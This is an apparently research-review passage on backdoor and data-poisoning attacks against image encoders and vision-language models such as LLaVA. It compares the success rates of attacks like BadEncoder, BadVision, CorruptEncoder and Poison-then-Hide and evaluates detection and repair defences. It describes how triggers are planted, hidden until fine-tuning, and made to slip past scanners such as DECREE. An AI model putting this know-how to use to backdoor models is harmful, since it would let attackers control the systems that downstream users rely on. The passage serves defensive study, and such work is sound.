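| Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Target label without backdoor | Attack success |
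|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Traffic signs | 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
| Google | STL10 photographs | 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
| Google | House-number digits | 73.77% | 32.28% | 99.93% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | STL10 photographs | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | House-number digits | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
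| CLIP, captions only | Traffic signs | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| CLIP, captions only | STL10 photographs | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| CLIP, captions only | House-number digits | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

The fourth column gives the share of stamped images that a classifier built on the clean encoder assigned to the target class. The researchers stamped every test image, including those of the target class, so about 10% is normal when there are ten equally common classes.

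The digit results are much weaker evidence than their success rates suggest. With captions alone, CLIP classified only 11% of clean digits correctly, barely better than guessing, and the version without the backdoor already labelled 54% of the stamped images as zero, the target digit. The backdoor made the labels uniform, but this model could hardly recognise a zero anyway. The STL10 results are more convincing because the classifiers were accurate and rarely chose the target label without the backdoor.

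Jia and his co-authors' attack worked almost as well on small encoders, which were ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 or STL10. With one target image, the success rate ranged from 95.04% to 99.73% across six combinations of encoder and task, which leaves little room for a higher rate on larger models.

However, all these tests assume that the student classifies the target image correctly. An attacker with one photograph and no access to the student can't be sure that it does.

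### Which image the attacker holds

The researchers tested this assumption with three pictures of trucks from the internet, using the CIFAR-10 encoder and the STL10 student. Used one at a time, the pictures gave attack success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The student classified the first picture correctly and misclassified the other two. Using all three together gave a success rate of 99.24%.

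The 99.73% in the main results comes from the first picture. The mean over the three single-image attacks is 37.2%. This is a fairer estimate of what an attacker with a random truck picture could expect, though a very rough one. Clean accuracy stayed between 75.3% and 76.2% in all four attacks, so it can't be used to tell whether the backdoor works.

Xue and Lou (2022), in *ESTAS*, repeated the single-image test with more pictures. They ran BadEncoder on a ResNet18 encoder and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using ten randomly chosen pictures of tabby cats, one at a time, as the target image. The success rates, from lowest to highest, were 0.05%, 0.26%, 0.42%, 0.91%, 1.03%, 1.37%, 3.22%, 46.20%, 75.31% and 77.92%. They count three successes in the text but mark only the two highest in the table.

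The failed attacks mostly sent triggered images to one wrong class. In seven of them that class was house cats or alley cats, and in the attack with 46.20% success it was toy terriers. Xue and Lou point out that the encoder gives different kinds of cat similar feature vectors, so the vector for a picture of a tabby can easily lie among those for alley cats.

The ten rates average about 21% with a standard deviation of 31 points, roughly three quarters of the largest possible for that mean, so most attacks either largely worked or hardly worked at all. Yao and colleagues' runs on digits may have split the same way.

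A correctly classified target image may not be enough, either. The students in the cat test had an average clean accuracy of 61%, yet at most three of the ten pictures worked. Tabby cats may be harder to classify than the average class. Xue and Lou were also promoting their own attack, so their version of BadEncoder may have been less well tuned than the original.

Their attack reached between 92.72% and 99.90% with the same ten pictures. The attacker trains the encoder from scratch and builds in the backdoor during training, so the features of the target class can form around it. This needs far more access and computing power than altering a finished encoder, but the result shows that a single random image can be enough on a model as small as ResNet18.

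Some later one-image results don't test whether the choice of image matters. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) describes an attack that uses a barely visible trigger and succeeded 99.95% of the time on CLIP with house-number digits. It reused BadEncoder's target images, which were already known to work.

### Several images as insurance

Jia and colleagues conclude from the truck test that the attack works as long as the student classifies at least one of the target images correctly. On this account, extra images act as insurance against a bad one. If each image works with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three works is

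1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

so an attacker's chance of success rises from 70% to 97.3%. With a probability of 0.2, closer to the result for tabby cats, three images give only 49% and ten give 89%. Pictures from the same source are likely to fail together, which would make these figures too optimistic.

The averaging argument for the latent backdoor is different. An average can work even if every image would have failed alone, because their errors may cancel out. It can also fail even if one of the images would have worked alone. For example, suppose that three target images lie at 2, −1.5 and −1 on a line, and the student assigns everything above 0 to the target class. An attacker who needs only one good image succeeds because of the image at 2, but an attacker who aims at the mean fails, because the mean is −0.17.

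BadEncoder's own formula does not guarantee insurance. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the target images' feature vectors, scaled to length 1, and v is a triggered image's vector, also of length 1, the sum of their similarities is

v · u₁ + v · u₂ + v · u₃ = v · (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)

This is largest when v points in the mean direction of the three. So as long as the target images stay where they are, L₀ favours an average, which two bad images could pull into the wrong class. In the truck test, the average may have landed among the trucks anyway, or the tuning may have moved the three target images closer together, which L₁ discourages but does not prevent. One test with one set of three images isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

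*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid bad target images by scoring candidates on how distinctive they are of their class, how easily triggered images can reach them in feature space, and how stable their features are. The attacker then combines the feature vectors of the best candidates. The number of images used depends on the target. The attack succeeded 93.14% to 99.67% of the time across nine pairs of pre-training and user datasets, with each rate averaged over five runs. The attack also uses a second network to tailor the trigger to each picture, so these rates don't show how much the extra target images contributed.

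### The latent backdoor on a small encoder

Jia and colleagues also ran the latent backdoor attack, using Yao and colleagues' published code and the same single target image as for BadEncoder. Besides this image, they gave the attacker 10% or 50% of the user's test images from the other classes, and they measured the attack's success on the rest.

| Task | Latent backdoor, 10% of images | Latent backdoor, 50% of images | BadEncoder |
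|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 7.14% | 12.63% | 98.7–98.8% |
| House-number digits | 0.19% | 24.16% | 99.1–99.2% |
| STL10 photographs | 9.63% | 12.77% | 99.4–99.6% |

The latent backdoor barely worked. A student built on the clean encoder assigned 10.38% of stamped STL10 images and 37.53% of stamped digit images to the target class. The backdoor's success rate was close to that baseline on STL10 and below it on digits.

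This looks like strong evidence against Yao and colleagues' conclusion that one image is enough, but the encoder was a ResNet18, which is not large by today's standards. With about 11 million parameters, it lies between their traffic-sign network, where attack success fell 30 points with one target image, and their face network, where it fell 8 points on faces and 21 on irises. If size determined success, the latent backdoor should have worked on roughly 70% to 92% of triggered inputs. It worked on far fewer, so parameter count alone does not predict the outcome.

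The re-run can't show why the attack failed. Jia and his co-authors give no results for the latent backdoor with several target images, so the single image may not have been the problem. Yao and colleagues designed their attack for teacher models trained on labelled classes, and it may work poorly on a contrastive encoder with a new classifier on top. Their procedure also retrains the model before planting the backdoor, which could have changed how the target image was classified, even though BadEncoder's students classified it correctly.

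A shortage of non-target images is a less likely cause. Half of STL10's non-target test images is about 3,600, more than the 3,000 that Yao and colleagues used in their successful attack on faces. Still, going from 10% to 50% raised success on every task, so more data might have helped further. The researchers were also comparing a rival's attack with their own, as in the cat test, and had less reason to tune the rival's. To test the effect of encoder size, researchers would need to run the same attack on a small and a large encoder with comparable training, using one target image and then several.

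### Encoders inside vision-language models

Vision-language models pass an encoder's output to a language model, which describes the image or answers questions about it. Developers often leave the encoder frozen, so a backdoor in it can spread to every system that uses it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack that makes a vision-language model describe any triggered image as if it were one particular target image.

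The attacker first searches for a faint pattern, spread over the whole image, that moves the clean encoder's output towards its output for the target picture. The attacker then tunes the encoder to make the two outputs match, while keeping its output for clean images unchanged. As in the latent backdoor, the encoder needs less tuning when the trigger is optimised. On CLIP, the mean similarity between triggered images and the target picture after tuning was 0.66 with an unoptimised trigger and 0.81 with an optimised one.

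Liu and Zhang attacked the CLIP encoder in the model LLaVA-1.5 and a larger encoder, EVA, in MiniGPT-4. They counted an attack as successful if the model's caption for a triggered image mentioned the target picture's main subject, such as a cat lying on a carpet. Over 10,000 images from five datasets, success was 100% on CLIP and 98% to 99% on EVA.

One target image is enough here partly because the attacker has a different goal. An attacker who wants a system to recognise an employee must guess where a future classifier will place that person's photographs. BadVision's attacker only wants the model to describe one known picture, so that picture doesn't have to represent a class. The task is harder in another way, because the encoder passes on more than 40,000 numbers per image, compared with the usual few hundred in classification.

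Liu and Zhang also adapted BadEncoder to this task, and their result seems to support the capacity explanation. The adapted attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of images with EVA but on an average of only 2.2% with CLIP. They suggest that CLIP, which has a smaller capacity, may have been unable to learn the backdoor while keeping its normal behaviour. Yao and colleagues' explanation is very similar, but here both models are large.

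But BadVision succeeded every time on the same CLIP encoder with one target image, so the encoder had enough capacity for such a backdoor. At most, BadEncoder needed more capacity than BadVision to do the same. The adapted BadEncoder attack also damaged CLIP badly. The mean similarity between the altered and original encoders' outputs for clean images fell to about 0.55, compared with 0.95 for BadVision, and LLaVA performed poorly even without the trigger. The tuning may therefore have gone wrong for reasons unrelated to capacity.

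The two encoders differ in more than size. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, while EVA learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Before any attack, ordinary images had a mean similarity to the target picture of about 0.29 in CLIP and 0.50 in EVA, so the attacker had to raise the similarity less in EVA. Liu and Zhang did not test the effect of size separately.

The size of the language model, by contrast, made no difference to BadVision. The altered CLIP encoder worked just as well in a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters as in one with 7 billion, because the backdoor is entirely in the encoder.

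### When the attacker only supplies data

To use BadEncoder or BadVision, an attacker must alter the encoder and get users to download it. With CorruptEncoder, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (2024), the attacker only has to place images where a developer will collect training data.

Many contrastive methods train an encoder to give two random crops of the same picture similar feature vectors. Each poisoned picture contains an object from a target image in one place and the trigger in another. When one crop shows the object and the other shows the trigger, the encoder learns similar vectors for both.

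The attackers used three target images to make 650 poisoned images, which made up 0.5% of the pre-training data. They compared the result with three earlier poisoning attacks, two of which used 650 target images.

| Attack | Target images | ImageNet classes used in pre-training | Other ImageNet classes | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 650 | 5.5% | 14.3% | 4.6% | 1% |
| CTRL | 650 | 28.8% | 20.5% | 35.4% | 18% |
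| PoisonedEncoder | 3 | 76.7% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| CorruptEncoder | 3 | 96.2% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 89% |

The way an attacker uses target images can matter much more than their number. SSL-Backdoor stamps the trigger directly on pictures of the target class. Both crops therefore come from the same picture, and the encoder learns only a weak link between the trigger and the class.

In CorruptEncoder, however, success rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the number of target images from one to four. Like Jia and his co-authors, they attribute this to the student being more likely to classify at least one of the images correctly.

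They also combined five additional target images with the original ones in some of the poisoned pictures, which pulled the originals' feature vectors towards the centre of the class. This raised success on the other ImageNet classes from 89.9% to 97.8% without increasing the total number of poisoned pictures. The extra images work more like averaging than like backups here, because they make each original more typical of its class.

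*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) found that CorruptEncoder's success rate stayed around 10%, the level of chance, on every encoder tested with CIFAR-10, even with 1% of the training images poisoned. The paper suggests that the pre-training data already contained many clean images of trucks, the target class, and that these interfered with the link to the trigger.

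That can't be the whole explanation, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests CorruptEncoder succeeded 96.2% of the time on a class that was also in the pre-training data. The ratio of clean to poisoned images was very different, though. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 clean truck images, or ten for every poisoned image at a poisoning rate of 1%. A class in the 100-class ImageNet subset averages about 1,300 images, or two for every poisoned image. If clean examples do weaken the link, an attacker who can only supply data would find rare classes easier to target than common ones.

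## Does the backdoor survive the user's own training and checks?

The latent backdoor survives only if the user doesn't retrain the altered layers. Yao and colleagues planted one in layer 14 of their 16-layer face network, then varied how many layers the user froze, from none to 15. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% if the user trained any layer before layer 14.

The user's training set contains no stamped faces, so training that changes those layers can move the stamped faces' feature vectors away from the target's, even if the user doesn't suspect a backdoor.

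However, the student became less accurate on clean images as the user trained more layers. The user in this experiment had the same 6,000 photographs throughout, about 92 per person, and a network this large can fit accidental details of such a small training set instead of what distinguishes the people in it. Retraining every layer is therefore least practical for users with very little data, who are also the users who most need a teacher.

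As a compromise, Yao and colleagues suggest that the user estimate the earliest layer where an attacker could plant a backdoor and train the network from about there onwards. The user might make this estimate by attacking a copy of the teacher. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, this approach would mean training only a few extra layers, though a better-equipped attacker might plant the backdoor in an earlier layer.

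### Pruning, blurring and Neural Cleanse

Yao and colleagues tried three other defences on the same face model. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean images, on the theory that a backdoor uses them, and then retrains the model on clean data. The attack's success rate began to fall only after the user removed a quarter of the neurons, and clean accuracy eventually dropped below 11.5%. Blurring every image before classifying it worked better, since the success rate fell faster than accuracy. But enough blur to push the success rate below 20% also cut accuracy from about 92% to below 65%.

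For each of a classifier's labels, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to every image. It flags a label if its pattern is unusually small. It can't find a latent backdoor in the teacher, because the teacher has no label for the target. On the student, it recovered a pattern very different from the real trigger, which Yao and colleagues count as a failure. That may be too strict, because a pattern can make the student put images in the target class without looking like the trigger. Yao and colleagues don't report whether Neural Cleanse flagged the right label.

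Later evidence suggests that scanning a classifier can sometimes reveal a backdoor in its encoder. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), Feng, Tao and colleagues scanned three classifiers built on one backdoored encoder. The scan flagged the classifier for house-number digits, which included the target class, with a score of 2.18 against a threshold of 2. It missed the backdoor in the other two, which did not include that class. A user who scans a classifier for one task therefore learns little about whether the encoder is safe for another.

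Yao and colleagues tested defences only against the multi-image attack, with 45 target images, so they did not measure whether a backdoor planted with one image is more fragile. It might be, because blurring may leave the stamped images further from the recorded vector, and in the two-class example above, that extra distance weakens the attack far more with one target image than with 45. Training an early layer already removes the multi-image backdoor completely, so a one-image backdoor could not be more fragile against that defence.

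### How often users keep the encoder frozen

Freezing is common with the largest image encoders. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) keeps its 7-billion-parameter encoder frozen by default and concludes that it gives strong results without further training. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a typical use, in which the researchers trained only a classifier with about 2.1 million parameters, 0.03% as many as the frozen encoder beneath it. According to *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, the developers of six encoders for pathology slides also report good results with frozen features. Developers of vision-language models often leave the image encoder frozen, and BadVision relies on this.

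Full training also remains common, especially in medicine. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, a comparison of 34 encoders on 39 tasks, describes it as widely used in practice and as the most common way to evaluate new models. It can improve results a lot, as *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* shows with RETFound, an encoder for images of the retina. With the encoder frozen, its AUROC on one set of images was 0.697, while an earlier study that trained the encoder reached 0.822 on the same set. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) So full training does not always cause the loss of accuracy that Yao and colleagues saw, and some users have a good reason, unrelated to security, to train every layer.

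Counts of published models also suggest that full training is more common than freezing the encoder. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) examined Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and found that people had almost always trained the whole model when it assigned labels instead of generating content. But someone who keeps an encoder frozen has only a small classifier to share and may never upload it, so this count probably understates how common freezing is. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, but that figure includes language models and doesn't separate full from partial training.

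A third approach, between freezing the encoder and training all of it, is to train only small sets of extra weights called adapters. *DinoDental* (2026) names LoRA, a type of adapter, alongside freezing and full training as widely used ways to adapt an encoder. *CRCFound*, an encoder for CT scans of colorectal cancer, also uses adapters.

If a user adds trainable modules before the planting layer, the feature vectors at that layer change even though the original weights stay frozen, so the argument that the backdoor survives no longer applies. In prompt tuning of CLIP, by contrast, the image features stay exactly as the attacker left them. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user trains a small network that adjusts the text describing each class, while both of CLIP's encoders stay frozen.

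### A backdoor that survives training every layer

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in encoders that the user then trains in full. One task was to tell tumour from healthy tissue in pathology images, and the attacker's target class was "no tumour". The user trained on images from three hospitals, and the model was tested on images from a fourth. The other task was to classify aerial photographs, and the target class was "parking lot".

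With only two classes, the ordinary attack success rate can mislead. On the pathology images, the latent backdoor's apparent 57% success rate included many images that really showed healthy tissue or that the model would have labeled healthy without the trigger. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, which is the share of all images outside the target class that the model assigns to that class only when the trigger is present.

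| Encoder | Task | Latent backdoor, flip rate | Poison-then-Hide, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pathology | 1.89% | 71.81% |
| ResNet-50 | Aerial photographs | 0.14% | 87.46% |
| CLIP | Aerial photographs | 0.62% | 48.91% |
| DINOv2 | Pathology | 2.49% | 40.47% |
| DINOv2 | Aerial photographs | 0.87% | 39.74% |

The latent backdoor had almost no effect, which agrees with Yao and colleagues' own result. But Jin and colleagues don't show that their version worked with frozen layers, so some of the failure may come from a poorly planted backdoor.

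Their own attack works more like *BadNets* than like the latent backdoor. The attacker trains the encoder on a labelled dataset that resembles the user's, in which some images stamped with the trigger carry the target label. Before release, the attacker suppresses the encoder's response to the trigger, and the user's ordinary training restores it. Since the false labels tie the trigger to the target class, the attacker needs clean target images mainly to teach the encoder what the class looks like.

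The attacker therefore does need the labelled dataset. For the aerial photographs, the attacker used RESISC, which has about 19,000 training images in 45 classes, while the user trained on a different collection that also had a parking-lot class. Encoders that had learned the attacker's dataset better before release tended to keep a stronger backdoor after the user's training (a correlation of 0.54).

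They also varied the amount of attacker data in a test where the user trained a ResNet18 on about 600,000 images to read house numbers.

| Attacker's images | Stamped images among them | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 150 | 55.3% | 97.6% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 58.4% | 97.4% |
| 73,000 | 3,650 | 51.8% | 97.6% |

More data made no clear difference. But 3,000 images of ten digits include about 300 of the target digit on average, far more than the 45 in Yao and colleagues' multi-image attack. Jin and colleagues did not vary the number of target images separately, so we can't tell from their test whether this attack would work with one target image.

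The attacker's dataset also has to look like the user's. When the attacker and the user both used house numbers, the flip rate was 45.2%. When the user trained on handwritten digits instead, the flip rate was 0.04%, although the model classified 99.4% of the digits correctly. The ten classes were the same, and only the style of the images had changed.

Overlap between the two datasets can be just as damaging to the attack. In one experiment, the flip rate fell from 99.6% to zero when the user's training set contained clean, correctly labelled copies of all 919 images the attacker had stamped. With copies of a quarter or half of them, the flip rate averaged just under 50% but varied widely between runs. Preparing the attack on a public dataset is therefore risky if the user may train on the same one. The user can't rely on this protection without knowing which images the attacker stamped.

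The attack can also survive when the user trains only a small share of the weights. When the user trained 2.54% of the parameters with LoRA, the attack succeeded 55.0% of the time, compared with an average of 54.1% after full training. This is weak evidence because it comes from one run on one small encoder, but it does not suggest that adapters are safer than full training.

An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label an image gets may need no target images. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats* (published online in 2022), considered users who keep a model's existing classes and add new ones. In their attack, the trigger lowers the scores of all the old classes by roughly the same amount, so the original model still picks the right class. Once the user adds new classes, those classes score higher than the old ones, and the model assigns the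 image to one of them.

The attacker used 5,000 of the model's original training images and none of the new classes. After the user had trained every layer on clean data, the stronger version of the attack still caused errors on 95.8% to 100% of triggered images across three datasets. If the user adds only one class, the attacker effectively gets a targeted backdoor for that class without having seen an example of it. The method depends on the old classes staying in the model, so it wouldn't work if the user replaced the final layer.

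### Scanning and repairing an encoder

A user who can't retrain the encoder can try to check it for a backdoor. Feng and colleagues designed DECREE for this purpose in 2023, when most existing scanners needed a classifier with labels. DECREE relies on a backdoored encoder giving very different images nearly the same feature vector when they carry the trigger. In a clean encoder, stamping a trigger on 1,024 photographs raised the average cosine similarity of their feature vectors only from 0.22 to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the similarity for the stamped photographs was 0.99.

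DECREE searches for the smallest patch that makes the encoder's outputs for a batch of unrelated images this similar. It flags the encoder if the patch amounts to less than a tenth of the image. The user needs the encoder's weights and some unlabelled images, which don't have to come from its training data, but doesn't need to guess the target class. The scan took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders.

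Feng and colleagues tested the DECREE scan on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. It caught all 297 backdoored encoders whose target was a single image, and wrongly flagged two clean encoders. Using only one target image therefore didn't hide a backdoor from this scan. However, the researchers kept only encoders where the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, which excludes backdoors built on a badly chosen image. DECREE might well catch those too, because it looks for a tight cluster of feature vectors, whatever class the cluster falls in.

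The remaining 36 encoders had captions as targets instead of an image, and DECREE missed three of them. All three were among the 12 aimed at house-number digits, so accuracy for that group fell to 87.5%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the attacker using several captions for one class, which spreads the triggered images over a wider area. Of these defence results, this one comes closest to showing an effect of the number of targets, but the evidence is weak because DECREE caught all 24 caption backdoors aimed at the other two classes.

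An attacker who knows how DECREE works can avoid it, but the attack then succeeds less often. Feng and colleagues built a backdoor that also pushed the triggered images' feature vectors apart. DECREE did not detect it, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They also found that DECREE may miss triggers spread over the whole image, because it searches for a small patch.

Jin and colleagues tested Poison-then-Hide against seven defences, including DECREE, Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning. Of the other four, MIMIC trains a cleaned copy of the encoder using a trusted one, and MARTINI reconstructs likely triggers and retrains the model to ignore them. DeDe tries to rebuild each image from its feature vector and rejects images it rebuilds badly. CLIP-Inspector searches for a separate trigger for each class. Most of the tests used ResNet-50 on aerial photographs, where the attack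 succeeded 87% of the time without a defence.

| Defence | What the user needs | Result against Poison-then-Hide |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Finished classifier, clean images | Flagged 1 of 5 classifiers, but named the wrong classes |
| DECREE | Encoder, unlabelled images | Flagged none of 5 encoders, before or after the user's training |
| Fine-Pruning | Model, clean training images | 60% success when applied before the user's training |
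| MIMIC | Trusted encoder, clean images | Under 4% success, rising to 20–47% after the user's training |
| MARTINI | Classifier, labelled images | 81.5% success after further training |
| DeDe | Clean images to train a decoder | Rejected 79–89% of clean images |
| CLIP-Inspector | Classifier's weights, unlabelled images, list of classes | Flagged 5 of 5 CLIP models and cut success to 2.15% |

Several treatments seemed to work until the user trained the model again. For instance, pruning the finished classifier cut the attack's success rate to 20% but reduced accuracy from 93% to 62%. More training on clean data restored the accuracy, but the attack's success rate rose to 48%. A user who measures the success rate right after a repair may therefore be falsely reassured, and only someone who already knows the trigger can measure it.

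CLIP-Inspector did much better: it correctly classified 47 of 50 models in tests by Jindal and colleagues. They designed it for backdoors in prompt-tuned models, where the attacker alters the small added network and leaves the encoders untouched. For each candidate class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint overlay that makes the model assign about 1,000 unrelated images to that class. It flags the model if this is much easier for one class than for the rest. To repair a flagged model, the user trains it on correctly labeled images with the recovered overlay added.

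Jin and colleagues adapted the method to fully trained CLIP models. It reduced the attack's success rate to 2.15%, about what chance would give with 45 classes, while accuracy stayed at 95%. They applied it only to backdoored CLIP models, so the false alarm rate in this setting is unknown. The user must also list the target class as a candidate, which isn't possible for someone who scans an encoder before deciding on a task.

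### Checking each image as it arrives

A user can check each image the encoder receives instead of judging the encoder itself. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs only the image and the encoder, and no training. It divides the image into 256 squares, covers up to three quarters of them one after another in random order, and records the feature vector after each step.

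For a clean image, the vector changes gradually as more of the picture is covered. For a triggered image, it hardly changes at first because the trigger determines almost all of it. Once the covered squares hide enough of the trigger, the vector changes abruptly because it now depends mostly on the rest of the picture. BackdoorIDS groups the recorded vectors by distance and rejects the image if they form more than one cluster.

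Huang and colleagues tested it on several attacks, including BadEncoder and BadVision. Drupe is a related attack that makes the feature vectors of triggered images harder to tell from those of clean ones, and BadCLIP is an attack on CLIP. In the table, a rejected clean image counts as an error.

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images rejected | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
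|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5%, 4.5% | 79.1%, 65.7% |
| Drupe | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1%, 7.6% | 75.0%, 56.0% |
| BadCLIP (vision transformer) | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100.0%, 4.1% | 61.4%, 46.9% |
| BadVision | 97.0% | 23.8% | 99.0%, 3.0% | 85.3, 68.7 (caption score) |

The check stops most attacks, but its false alarms are a serious problem. If one image in a thousand carries a BadEncoder trigger, the user will reject about 174 clean images for each triggered one. Dividing the image into 64 larger squares reduced false alarms on the BadCLIP model from 26% to 7%, but detection also fell from 96% to 86%. For some uses that would be a better balance. The check takes about 3.2 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5, which already needs about 9.9 seconds to process an image.

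Huang and colleagues did not vary the number of target images either, but their results on Drupe hint at what might happen with a weaker backdoor. The backdoor worked on 90% of the triggered images that BackdoorIDS caught, but on only 49% of those it missed. A trigger that dominates the feature vector less is harder to notice and also less likely to succeed. A single-image backdoor could fail for a different reason, which is that the trigger moves every image firmly to a vector in the wrong class, as happened with most of the tabby cats. BackdoorIDS should still detect the jump in that case, even though the attacker gains nothing from it.
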